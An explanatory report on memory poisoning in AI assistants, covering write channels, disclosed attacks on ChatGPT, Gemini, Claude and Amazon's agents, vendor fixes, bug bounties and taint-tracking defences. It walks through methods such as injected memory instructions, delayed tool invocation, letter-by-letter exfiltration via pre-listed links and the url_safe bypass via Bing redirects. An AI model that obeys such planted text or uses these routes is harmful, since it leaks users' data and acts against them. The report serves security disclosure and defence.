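# Locking Down Outside Writes to AI Assistant Memory After a Disclosed Vulnerability

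## What is assistant memory, and how can outside content write to it?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot answer questions and carry out tasks using a large language model, a system that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It can take information about a particular user into account only if that information is in its context, the limited amount of text that the assistant's software gives the model each time it responds. With assistant memory, the software stores information about the user and adds it to the context in later conversations, so someone who mentioned a nut allergy in March need not mention it again in June.

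Memory also gives strangers a way to influence those later conversations. Assistants read web pages, emails and shared files for their users, and text in that material can cause an assistant to save a false note or a standing instruction. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a 2024 post by the researcher Johann Rehberger, documents an early case. A vendor that learns of such a flaw has to stop outside text from planting these memories while keeping the feature useful. How hard that is depends on how memories are created, and much of the memory users want also comes from outside material.

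### What an assistant stores, and how it comes back

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant's long-term memory as a store S, a write function W that turns the current context into a change to the store, and a retrieval function R that takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries. Short-term memory is the context of the current session and disappears when the session ends.

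Memory entries come in several kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or their world, such as that she is vegetarian or that the grant report is due on 3 May. Experience memory records what the assistant did before and how it turned out, such as that a file would not convert until the assistant renamed it. A summary of past chats often mixes the two. Procedural memory holds steps that the assistant can load and follow for a matching task. Dash and colleagues regard it as the more serious target because the model carries out a stored procedure but only takes a stored fact into account.

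Retrieval puts saved entries back into the context as text. In the version of ChatGPT that Embrace The Red examined in 2024, the model wrote entries with a tool named "bio", and the software placed them at the end of the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions that precede the user's first message. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT now searches a user's history for relevant context when that is likely to improve the answer, rather than for every reply. It may also use what it finds to word a web search.

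In either design, the assistant can retrieve an entry without any record of the circumstances in which it wrote it. A note that the user prefers a certain airline reads the same whether the user typed it or the assistant picked it up from the airline's website. Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where entries came from. ChatGPT does show a list of sources under some replies, which can include a past chat, a file or an email, but OpenAI warns that the list may not cover every factor that shaped the reply.

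### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save on their own

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, the model wrote entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, typically a request to remember something. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the present system, a background process now goes through many past chats and synthesises what ChatGPT should carry forward, including details mentioned in passing. It also updates existing memories. For example, after the trip, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went. OpenAI had run a first version of this process alongside the saved list since April 2025 and has now built its memory architecture on it. Where the option exists, users can return to the older list of individual entries, which includes those they asked for and those ChatGPT added as useful context.

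ChatGPT's memory also draws on more than what users type. According to OpenAI, its sources can include files in the user's Library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. These app connections, called connectors, let the assistant read or act in another service.

Claude saves memories during a chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives the example of a user who mentions that a deadline has moved, which Claude then takes into account in the next conversation. Users can also tell Claude to remember something. Memory is on by default for individual plans, free and paid. Organisations on Team and Enterprise plans have their own rules, and a small number still use an older version that writes a synthesis of the user's chats every 24 hours. Most of Anthropic's limits on what Claude saves are based on subject. Claude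 leaves out health, religion, politics and similar topics unless the user opts in, and it does not store government ID numbers or financial account numbers even on request. One limit is based on the source of the information instead. Anthropic has designed Claude to save nothing from a chat once it has used someone's linked accounts in its Personal Finance feature.

Gemini's memory has several parts, each with its own switch. One stores what the user asks it to keep, either in the settings or in a chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the examples of a preference for vegetarian recipes and the fact that the user teaches English. Another part picks up key details and preferences from past chats without being asked, and Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* confirms that this setting is on by default. A third, Personal Intelligence,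 personalises answers using Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos and the user's search and YouTube history. Users must opt in and choose the apps, and Google at first offered it only to adults in the United States on a paid plan. In June, 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026) reported that Gemini's voice mode could use both past chats and some connected apps.

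To make Gemini forget something that came from a connected app, Google says the user has to disconnect the app and delete every chat in which the information appears. If the user only disconnects the app, Gemini might still use the information from a past chat. The contents of an email that Gemini read once can therefore remain available to it after the user disconnects the email app.

By late 2026, all three assistants save memories without the user having to say "remember". Users mostly control permissions, such as whether memory is on and which apps are connected, and the model chooses what to remember within those limits.

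### Why the model cannot tell whose words are whose

Indirect prompt injection is text in outside material that the model treats as an instruction. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a recipe page. The software joins the vendor's system prompt, any memories it has retrieved, the user's request and then the page into a single text. Below the ingredients, the page contains an instruction for assistants to remember that this reader prefers metric units. The user didn't ask for that and may not have seen it. If the model calls its memory tool to save the preference, the injection has worked.

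Much conventional software can avoid this kind of confusion because a programmer can send a database its command and the user's data separately, so the data never runs as a command. A language model has no such separation. It breaks everything in its context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them as a single sequence. Markers show where the user's turn begins and where a document begins, but they are tokens too. Training can make a model give these markers more weight, but a cleverly worded page can still overcome that tendency.

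Dash and colleagues call this weakness instruction-data boundary blindness, and they list a second one, source attribution failure, that matters at least as much for memory. When a context holds material from several sources, the model cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from, so it can save a false memory even if the material contains no instructions. For example, an assistant sorting a user's inbox might read a friend's forwarded email that says "I'm moving to Leeds in the autumn" and save a note that the user is moving to Leeds. This error is accidental, but an attacker can use the same confusion to plant a false fact with text that looks innocent.

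The limitation lies more in the model than in the product as a whole. When the surrounding software joins the pieces of text, it can still distinguish those that came from the user from those that came from a website. It can either discard that information or keep it as a provenance label, a record of where a piece of content came from. Dash and colleagues find that agents typically store whatever the model writes, without checking it first.

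### The four routes into memory

A memory write is any step that adds, changes or deletes an entry. Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels by what triggers the write and what determines its content.

| Write channel | What triggers the write | What determines the content | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to remember something | The instruction itself | A user types "remember that I cycle to work", and the assistant stores exactly that |
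| Standing policy | Any incoming content, which the model compares with a rule in the system prompt | The model's judgment of what fits the rule | A parent asks for a revision timetable, and the assistant stores the exam date |
| Summarisation | The context fills up, or the session ends | The summarising prompt and the model's sense of what matters | A long chat about holidays shrinks to a note that the user chose Porto in May |
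| Learned procedure | The course of a task: a new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction, a success | The agent's judgment that the steps are reusable | An agent repairs the dates in a spreadsheet and keeps the steps for next month's file |

The first channel, an explicit command, is a direct write because the assistant stores what the instruction contains without further reasoning. The other three are inferred writes. Each channel has a trigger condition and a decision function that takes the context and returns 1 (write) or 0 (do not write). For an explicit command, the function only has to detect an instruction. For the other channels, it involves the model's interpretation of the whole context. The trigger determines the channel, regardless of the kind of entry. For example, a user's request that an agent turn a finished task into a reusable skill is an explicit command, even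 though the result is a procedure.

Commercial assistants fit this scheme fairly well. The entries that Claude saves unprompted during a chat appear to come from a standing policy. ChatGPT's background synthesis and Claude's older daily summary are closest to summarisation, although a background job or a timer triggers them rather than a full context window.

Outside content gets through each channel for a different reason. With explicit commands, the model fails to separate a document's text from the user's instructions (boundary blindness), so it carries out a memory request written in the document. In a variant called delayed tool invocation, the request takes effect only after the user types an ordinary affirmative reply, which makes it look like the user asked for the write.

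Under a standing policy, an agent can save information to memory without a specific command. OpenClaw, one of two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, had a system prompt with an instruction to save relevant or important information, but no definition of what counts. A fabricated claim that sounds relevant meets such a rule as well as a true one does. An attacker can also supply a false record of a past success, which the agent then saves as experience and imitates.

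Summarisation inherently mixes sources. Summarisation prompts typically give the model no rule for separating trusted text from untrusted text, so it condenses the whole context by apparent importance, and repetition makes a claim seem important. A long outside document can even trigger summarisation by using up the context. Some evidence suggests that summarisation distorts claims even without an attacker. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, PASB, in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less, which suggests that they had relied on it partly because of how the notes were worded.

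Learned procedures can get worse with use. Nous Research's Hermes, the other agent in the tests, saves new skills without any inspection. It then treats every step that runs without an error as validated and builds later revisions on it, so a bad step that causes no error becomes harder to remove.

The attacks succeeded about half the time on average across OpenClaw and Hermes. That rate may not hold for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which have their own prompts and safeguards, but the channels can apply to any assistant with the corresponding feature.

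### Three things a vendor might mean by an outside write

An external write is a memory write whose content or trigger comes from material the user did not author. The definition is deliberately broad, and a vendor that promises to stop external writes could mean any of three different events.

In one case, outside text commands the write, as on the recipe page. This is the only clearly illegitimate case. The author of a web page has no authority over the reader's assistant, and a reader who asked for a summary has not asked it to remember anything. Some of these commands may be well meant. A company style guide, for example, might include a line telling assistants to remember its spelling rules. The vendor can still block such writes with little inconvenience, because an employee who wants the rules remembered can tell the assistant herself.

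In another case, outside text supplies a fact and the model chooses to save it. For example, an airline emails a user that her flight has moved to the 14th, and the assistant connected to her inbox saves the new date. People connect their inboxes partly for this. Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory* tells users of Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for businesses, that they can connect specific data sources to enhance its memory, which presents writes from outside material as a benefit. A forged email with a false date would reach memory the same way, without needing to contain anything that looks like an instruction. A false statement isn't proof of an attack either, since an honest newsletter can be wrong. The forgery differs from the genuine notice in who sent it and why, which the text alone may not show.

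The user may also ask the assistant to keep outside text, as when moving from one assistant to another. Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, announced that Gemini users could bring over their memories and preferences from other AI apps, and Anthropic offers an experimental import. The imported text is a list of statements about what the user likes and how the assistant should behave, which is nearly the same as what a poisoned document contains. Dash and colleagues count phrases like "the user prefers" among the marks of an injected memory command, but these phrases are fine in an import because the user asked for it.

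That permission has limits, though, because someone who tells an assistant to remember everything in a forty-page shared file has authorised the write without having read every line. A hidden sentence on page 31 would be saved with the rest. Delayed tool invocation makes permission even harder to judge, because it gets the user to supply what looks like consent. A vendor can therefore refuse commands from outside text on principle, but for facts and user requests it has to decide how much useful memory to give up to keep bad entries out.

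### What an attack needs

In the threat model of Dash and colleagues, the attacker is an outsider who can place text where an assistant will read it, but cannot open the memory store, alter the system prompt, pose as the user or see the model's reasoning. To succeed, a poisoning attack must trigger a memory write, the resulting entry must contain what the attacker wants, even if only in paraphrase, and a later session must retrieve the entry and act on it.

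The chance that an attack works from end to end is the product of the chances at each step:

p(attack) = p(write) × p(chosen content, given a write) × p(retrieval and effect, given both)

Published rates often cover only part of this chain. Dash and colleagues count a poisoning attack as successful once the store contains the target entry, which covers the first two factors. Other tests start with an entry already in the store and measure how often it changes behaviour. Lin and colleagues caution that this conditional rate is not the rate for the whole attack. If an assistant stores the attacker's entry in 50% of attempts, and a stored entry changes a later answer 40% of the time, the whole attack works in 20% of attempts.

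The attacker needs all three conditions, so a vendor can stop the attack by reliably breaking any one of them. But the vendor doesn't get many chances, because one poisoned entry can act in session after session with no further effort from the attacker, whereas an ordinary injected instruction works only while the text that carries it is in the context. The write may also precede the damage by weeks. Lin and colleagues observe that a detector that examines a single exchange therefore never covers both the write and the damage.

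The patches available to a vendor target the memory write, the content of the entry, or its later retrieval. Some try to prevent the write by blocking it once outside text has entered the conversation, or by asking the user to approve each new entry. Filters and specially trained models reject entries that look planted. Other measures limit the harm from bad entries that do get stored, by restricting when the assistant may use a memory or what a memory may cause it to do.

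## How have vendors responded to reported memory poisoning?

Since 2024, security researchers have reported memory flaws to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon. OpenAI, the vendor in about half of these cases, mainly blocked the ways an attacker could collect a user's data, but outside text could sometimes still write to ChatGPT's memory afterwards. The other companies' responses vary more. Nearly all accounts of these responses come from the researchers, many of whom work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, and the vendors have said little about individual fixes.

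### ChatGPT in 2024: OpenAI fixes a leak

Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind Embrace The Red, sent OpenAI his first report on ChatGPT's memory in May 2024, soon after the feature's launch. He found that an uploaded image could write memories, as could a Google document that ChatGPT read through a connector. Each bullet point in the document became a separate entry. With web pages, ChatGPT fetched the text but at first did not call the memory tool. Rehberger suspected that OpenAI had added some protection for browsing. He thought it was probably in the model's behaviour rather than in the surrounding software, because he could get around it with different wording. For example, having the page request a picture as well as a memory worked, though only some of the time. Injected text could also add dozens of false entries at once or delete all stored memories.

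OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that the attack is a security problem because it changes data stored in the user's profile and affects every later conversation. The label can matter in practice because a company's security team usually tracks a vulnerability until someone fixes it, whereas a weakness in how the model behaves may improve only gradually, through training.

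In June 2024 he sent a second report, this time demonstrating data theft in the ChatGPT app for macOS. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the attack. When the user opens a web page or document containing the injection, ChatGPT saves a memory telling it to include an image from the attacker's server in its replies. The image can be invisible. Its web address contains what the user has just typed, so the attacker receives that text when the app loads the image. Because the instruction is in memory, this exfiltration (sending a user's data to an attacker) continues in every new chat.

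Rehberger had reported exfiltration through images in April 2023, before ChatGPT had a memory. That December, OpenAI responded with a check called url_safe. Before the app displays a link or an image, it sends the address to an OpenAI service, which checks whether it is safe to show. Each app had to run the check itself, and the web version did but the iPhone app did not. OpenAI then released its macOS and Android apps without the check too. It fixed the macOS app in September 2024, about three months after the SpAIware report and seventeen months after the first report on images.

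The fix stopped the app from sending conversations to a third party by loading images, but it did not stop outside content from writing to memory. Rehberger stated at the time that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store arbitrary memories. Even in the updated app, a shared document could therefore add a false fact or a biased instruction to ChatGPT's memory.

### ChatGPT in 2025: new ways around the checks

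OpenAI does not publish the rules behind url_safe. Researchers at Tenable, a security company, inferred from tests that it considers whether the domain is trusted, what extra data the address contains and what has come up in the conversation. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) reports that addresses from Microsoft's search engine Bing always passed. Bing gives each search result a tracking link that starts at bing.com and redirects to the page, so an attacker whose page Bing had indexed could get a trusted address that led to the attacker's site. An attacker can't add a user's data to a tracking link, but can collect a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and have ChatGPT load them in the order that spells out the data. Tenable reported this on 10 December 2024. OpenAI acknowledged the report but had not resolved the problem when Tenable published its advisory,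 whose last entry is from March 2025.

A second Tenable report, from the end of December 2024, concerned memory directly. When ChatGPT opens a web page, it passes the job to a separate model that Tenable calls SearchGPT, which cannot see the user's memories. This separation should limit what an injection on the page can steal, but SearchGPT's answer still goes back to ChatGPT as text. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* explains that an injection could make SearchGPT include an instruction in its answer, which ChatGPT then followed, updating its memory. An attacker could place the injection in a comment under a popular article, without owning the site.

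OpenAI directed Tenable to Bugcrowd, a platform that handles bug reports for companies. Tenable said it could not use the platform and sent its report directly. It then asked for updates six times between 12 January and 16 March 2025, and its timeline shows no reply. The advisory lists the flaw as unpatched. In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* included the memory technique among seven findings and reported that Tenable had worked with OpenAI to fix some of them. Several demonstrations still worked on GPT-5, but Tenable showed the memory attack on the older GPT-4o. It is unclear from Tenable's account whether OpenAI had stopped the memory write by then.

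OpenAI responded quite differently to another Tenable report, *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), which concerns links that open ChatGPT with a prompt already filled in. The site submitted the prompt as soon as the page loaded, so one click on a stranger's link could send ChatGPT an instruction to save something to memory. Tenable reported this on 15 April 2025, and a week later OpenAI had a fix running for 1% of users. The fix reached everyone by the end of the month, but Tenable found on 6 May that the problem persisted. On 11 July OpenAI said it had improved the link check and added protection against automatic submission, using information from the browser about where a request comes from. This change acts on the entry point, before any memory write. OpenAI could make it in ordinary software because recognising a request from another website doesn't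 require judging what the prompt means.

### ZombieAgent and the public-index rule

On 26 September 2025 the security company Radware reported a set of attacks that combined memory with connected email. By then OpenAI had added more protections. ChatGPT would open web addresses only exactly as it received them, so it could not add a user's data to the end. OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat once it had used a connector, but ChatGPT could still use a connector after using memory.

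Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the attack got past both measures. To leak data, the attacker supplied a list of complete addresses, one for each letter and digit, and had ChatGPT open them in sequence, much as Tenable had done with Bing's links. To make the leak permanent, the attacker shared a file that caused ChatGPT to store two rules in memory when the user gave it the file. One rule told ChatGPT to read a certain email from the attacker and follow its instructions before answering any message, and the other told it to save any sensitive information the user shared. The instructions for stealing data were in the email, so the memory entry did not need to contain them. In another attack, which sent no data out, Radware used memory writes to alter a user's stored medical history, after which ChatGPT gave misleading health advice.

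Bugcrowd reproduced the leak within four days and forwarded the report to OpenAI. It contacted OpenAI again on 28 October, after Radware asked about progress, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026). The timeline does not describe the fix or show whether a shared file can still write to memory.

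The only specific account of the change comes from an Ars Technica article published the same day, which Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026) reproduces in part. ChatGPT is no longer allowed to open a link from an email unless the link appears in a well-known public index or the user typed it into the chat. Pascal Geenens, Radware's vice president for threat intelligence, told Ars Technica that such guardrails are "a quick fix to stop a specific attack".

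Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explained a very similar rule, though it doesn't mention Radware or memory. A web crawler with no access to users' conversations compiles an index of addresses found on the open web. Before ChatGPT fetches an address automatically, the software checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it is, someone published it independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If it isn't, ChatGPT either looks for another site or shows the user a warning with the full link.

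OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but found it inadequate for two reasons. Trusted sites often redirect to other sites, which is how Tenable had used Bing. A strict list would also produce many false alarms, and people learn to click through constant warnings. The index rule is an improvement because it covers the whole address. It may still have a gap, since each address can be public while the order in which ChatGPT opens them reveals a secret. OpenAI doesn't discuss that case in its post. It does warn that the rule doesn't ensure a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, so a page that passes the check can still contain text intended to write a memory.

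### How Google handled three reports on Gemini

In December 2024 Rehberger reported to Google that a document could plant false entries in Gemini's saved information. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Gemini generally did not call its memory tool while reading untrusted material, but he bypassed this protection with delayed tool invocation, which postpones the write until the user next replies. He had reported that technique to Google more than a year earlier. Google assessed the problem as an abuse-related risk of low likelihood and low impact. It did not promise a fix, but said in the ticket that the product team might still decide to make one.

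Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that requires a fix, from an abuse risk, which is a product feature that someone can use in an unexpected and harmful way. Google says such features often shouldn't be disabled but need protections against exploitation at scale. Gemini's memory fits the description of an abuse risk because the tool is designed to store whatever the model sends it. The low likelihood rating also makes sense, because the victim has to open the attacker's document and then keep talking in the same chat, which Rehberger compared to a phishing attack, and Gemini displays a notice when it saves something. He disagreed about the impact, because a false memory can matter a good deal to the person who has it even if few people are affected.

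Google's tone was very different a few months later. On 22 February 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair reported the attacks they later published as *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025). They hid instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. Their 14 demonstrated scenarios included Gemini opening the windows in someone's flat, turning on a boiler, starting a video stream and leaking the subject lines of emails. One of their five classes of attack was permanent memory poisoning, which they included for completeness, crediting Rehberger with the demonstration. Google therefore learned nothing new from this part of the report, having already rated that attack as low risk.

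Google asked for 90 days and began what it called a focused, high-priority effort. It required explicit confirmation for risky operations involving Workspace data, several apps at once or home devices. It improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to filter out malicious instructions. Google says it then reran the original attacks with many variations and found the defences robust, but its statement includes no figures. The researchers had rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, and they judged that the new measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

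Google does not list memory writes among the actions that require confirmation. Its classifier may well catch instructions to save a memory, but Google has not claimed to have stopped attackers from writing to memory this way. The household attacks are the most obvious difference from Rehberger's report, which ended with a false entry about a user's age and favourite foods. The impact is much harder to call low when an attacker can open a stranger's windows.

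Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* describes an attack similar to memory poisoning. Gemini could personalise its answers from the user's Google search history, and a malicious web page could add to that history by making the visitor's browser send searches the visitor never typed. Gemini later read those searches as text from the user and could reveal the user's saved information or location through a link. The search history served the same purpose as memory here, although Gemini does not write to it.

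Tenable reported the vulnerability on 4 April 2025, and a day later Google again put the report in the abuse category. It nevertheless paid a bounty within six days of the report and rolled back the vulnerable model. The rollback addressed both the leak and the reading of planted searches. Tenable waited until 25 July for details of the fix and agreed to several delays before publishing.

### Claude and Amazon's agents

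The disclosed case closest to memory poisoning in an Anthropic product involves Claude Code, a programming assistant that runs on the user's own computer. Cisco found that a malicious software package could rewrite Claude Code's memory, and gentic.news covered the finding shortly after 30 March 2026. When a user asks Claude to set up a project and approves installing its packages, the malicious package runs a script that overwrites Claude's memory files. Because the script changes the files directly, no text has to persuade the model to save anything. Claude Code then loaded the first 200 lines of each file into its system prompt, where they had the same standing as Anthropic's own instructions. In Cisco's demonstration, Claude advised the user to keep a secret key in a source file that others could read, and gave no warning.

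As of version 2.1.50, Anthropic no longer places memories in Claude Code's system prompt, which Cisco says significantly reduces their authority over the model. Anthropic did not treat the ability to write to the memory files as a flaw. It told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine and any script running as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. A malicious package can therefore still edit the files. Much conventional software has the same limit, since a program can usually change the files of the user who runs it.

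A chain of flaws in Claude's web version less clearly involves writing to memory. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a link that filled Claude's chat box with an apparently normal prompt and hidden instructions. When the user pressed Enter, Claude followed both, and an attacker could reach the user's past conversations and memory. Expert Insights' *Claude AI Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal Chat Data Through Hidden Prompts* (18 March 2026) reports that the full chain also included data exfiltration. By the time Oasis Security published, Anthropic had fixed the prompt injection that served as the entry point and was still working on the remaining issues.

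In Amazon's case, it is unclear who has to act, because other companies use its Bedrock Agents service to build their own assistants. The service creates memories by summarising each session when it ends. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant on Bedrock Agents and had the assistant read a malicious web page. The text on the page targeted the summarising step, so the assistant behaved normally during the chat, but the summary carried the attacker's instructions into memory. When the user came back days later to book a trip, the assistant secretly sent the booking details to the attacker.

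Unit 42, whose work Automation Switch dates to 9 October 2025, says this is not a vulnerability in Bedrock and attributes it to the general problem of prompt injection. Amazon called the concern easy to mitigate and pointed to Bedrock Guardrails, an optional filter with a setting for prompt attacks. Unit 42 had run its test without the filter and with Amazon's default summarising prompt. It repeats Amazon's view that the built-in protections can stop this attack but reports no test with them on. Amazon's answer leaves the outcome dependent on each developer, and a user of a travel assistant cannot know whether its developer enabled the filter.

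Amazon gave a similar answer about permissions in AgentCore, its newer platform for agents. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* describes Unit 42's April 2026 report that the access rights created by a starter toolkit let any agent read and poison the memories of every other agent in the account. The flaw is in access control, not in how a model reads outside text, but one compromised agent could use it to reach many memories. According to Unit 42, Amazon added a warning to its documentation that the default rights are for development and testing.

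### What the bug bounties reward

OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the programme accepts issues that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. OpenAI closed Rehberger's May 2024 report for that reason, but researchers could now submit a similar report to this programme.

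A report of memory poisoning might still not qualify. OpenAI accepts attacks in which outside text reliably makes a victim's agent perform a harmful action or leak sensitive information, so the researcher would have to show that saving a false memory is itself harmful. The behaviour must also be reproducible at least 50% of the time, which is close to the average success rate that Dash and colleagues measured for memory poisoning. This minimum excludes flukes, which are common with language models, but it also excludes attacks that work on only one reader in five, and these can still do a lot of damage from a popular website.

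Google runs a separate bounty for AI products, with a category that fits memory poisoning more closely. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* calls this category "context manipulation" and describes it as the persistent manipulation of an AI environment without significant user interaction. The limit on user interaction could exclude attacks that take effect only after the user types a reply. Particle News puts the maximum reward at $5,000 for this category and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. SecurityWeek reports that the top base reward, $20,000, is for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in a flagship product. Planting a memory arguably does that too, so the amount may depend on which category Google applies.

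Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* also gives two reasons for initially excluding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. They typically affect only the session of the person who writes them, and it is hard to decide when two of them are the same bug. Memory poisoning harms someone other than the attacker, so the first reason doesn't apply to it, but the second does because an attacker can word the same false memory in countless ways.

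### Do vendors close the exit and leave the write?

The OpenAI cases suggest that vendors act fastest when a researcher demonstrates data theft, and that they then block the route used to steal the data without stopping outside content from writing to memory. The evidence for the second point is stronger. OpenAI's SpAIware fix still let outside content write to memory, according to Rehberger. The reported ZombieAgent fix restricts links. Google's response to the calendar attacks included link detection and confirmations for actions, but Google announced no change to how Gemini saves memories.

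Data theft doesn't reliably bring a quick fix, though. OpenAI took about three months to fix SpAIware and almost as long to fix ZombieAgent, while Tenable's December 2024 report, which also showed that memories could be stolen, had brought no visible result after eleven weeks. OpenAI responded most quickly to the links with a ready-made prompt, where it had a first fix for the entry point running within a week. Anthropic also fixed an entry point first in the Claude web case. In Claude Code, it reduced the influence of stored memories after a demonstration that involved bad advice but no theft. Google's rollback of search personalisation is another exception.

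The quicker fixes may all be ones that ordinary software could make. A program can definitively check whether an address is in an index or whether a request came from another website, but deciding whether a user wanted the assistant to remember a line from a shared file often takes judgment. This is only a plausible reading, because it rests on around a dozen cases, and the sample is skewed towards flaws that researchers chose to publish. The sample also leaves out changes that vendors didn't announce. Rehberger found unannounced protections in ChatGPT's browsing in 2024, and the wording of his SpAIware page stopped working that July until he found a replacement. OpenAI may have made some memory writes harder without saying so.

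A vendor with limited time should probably stop the data leak before restricting memory writes. Nobody can take back data that has reached an attacker, but a user can delete a false memory once she finds it. A link check also protects against injections that never touch memory, and blocking all external writes would remove entries that people want.

But the case for closing only the exits is weaker. Radware's false medical history would have caused harm even with every exit closed. Researchers also keep finding ways around the fixes. They got around url_safe with Bing's links, then got around the ban on altered addresses with a list of complete ones. If the planted instruction is still in memory when someone finds the next way out, the attacker may not need to reach the user again. The argument that attacks are unlikely is also weaker now, since Microsoft (2026) has observed numerous real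 attempts to plant product recommendations in assistants' memories through links.

The table lists the main cases by report date, or by publication date if the researchers give no other date. "Not stated" means that the researchers' and vendors' accounts do not settle the point.

| Case | Reported | How the vendor classed it | What changed | Could outside content still write to memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
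| ChatGPT memory, Embrace The Red | May 2024 | Model safety issue | No announced change | Yes |
| SpAIware in ChatGPT, Embrace The Red | June 2024 | Not stated | OpenAI closed the image leak in the macOS app in September 2024 | Yes |
| Gemini saved information, Embrace The Red | December 2024 | Abuse risk, low likelihood and low impact | No promised fix | Yes, when Rehberger published |
| ChatGPT memory through SearchGPT, Tenable | 30 December 2024 | Not stated | No fix by March 2025; OpenAI had fixed some of Tenable's findings by November | Yes in March 2025; later status not stated |
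| Calendar, email and document attacks on Gemini, Nassi and colleagues | 22 February 2025 | Accepted under Google's AI reward programme | Confirmations, link detection, a classifier | Not stated |
| Gemini search personalisation, Tenable | 4 April 2025 | Abuse risk | Google rolled back the vulnerable model | Not stated; the attack wrote to search history |
| ChatGPT links with a ready-made prompt, Tenable | 15 April 2025 | Not stated | Protection against automatic submission, July 2025 | Restricted for this route only |
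| ZombieAgent in ChatGPT, Radware | 26 September 2025 | Not stated | Fix on 16 December 2025, reportedly limits on links from emails | Not stated |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents, Unit 42 | Published October 2025 | Easy to mitigate with existing features | No reported change to the product | Yes, in the tested set-up without Guardrails |
| Claude web chat, Oasis Security | Published March 2026 | Not stated | Anthropic fixed the injection first | Not stated; the reported harm was access to memory |
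| Claude Code memory files, Cisco | Published about April 2026 | Users are responsible for the packages they install | Memories no longer enter the system prompt | Yes, through a script the user runs |

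## Can a vendor block memory writes once outside content has entered a conversation?

A vendor can use ordinary software to block most memory writes once outside content has entered a conversation, without relying on the model to recognise an attack. The software that assembles the context can identify which pieces came from outside, so it can block all saving after one arrives. For this to work, the vendor has to count every source of outside text, and the block has to last as long as that text can influence the model. Researchers found blocks of this kind in both Gemini and ChatGPT, but Gemini's ended too soon and ChatGPT's missed some sources.

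### How the block works

The underlying method is taint tracking, in which software marks outside content as untrusted and carries the mark over to everything derived from it. At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, worked out how to do this for AI agents. In the simplest version, every piece of text has one of two labels, trusted (T) or untrusted (U). When the software combines two pieces, the result takes the lower level of trust. With ⊔ standing for "combined with":

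T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

Applied to memory, the rule has three steps:

1. The software labels each piece of text as it enters the context. The system prompt and the user's own messages are T, and a web page is U.
2. Whatever the model produces gets the combined label of everything in its context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts the model drew on.
3. When the model calls the memory tool, the software checks the label on that call. It saves the entry if the label is T and refuses if it is U.

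A recipe page might contain a hidden request to remember that the reader prefers metric units. The user's question is labeled trusted (T), but once the page enters the conversation, everything the model produces is labeled untrusted (U). If the model follows the hidden request and calls the memory tool, the software refuses the call. The software never examines the request's wording, so clever wording doesn't help the attacker.

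A vendor can instead train the model, or instruct it in the system prompt, not to save anything after reading outside text. This makes attacks less likely to work, but the model still decides whether to save, and the attacker's text can influence that decision. For example, Rehberger got past ChatGPT's early protection for browsing by changing his wording.

Costa and colleagues measured the difference on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks while exposed to planted text meant to divert it. Against an unprotected agent based on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. A defence called Tool Filter, which has the model discard the tools it won't need before it starts, reduced that to 20. When software checked the labels before each tool call, the researchers counted no successful attacks with any of the three agent designs they tried. AgentDojo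 tests single sessions rather than lasting memory, but saving a memory is also a tool call, so the same check could cover it.

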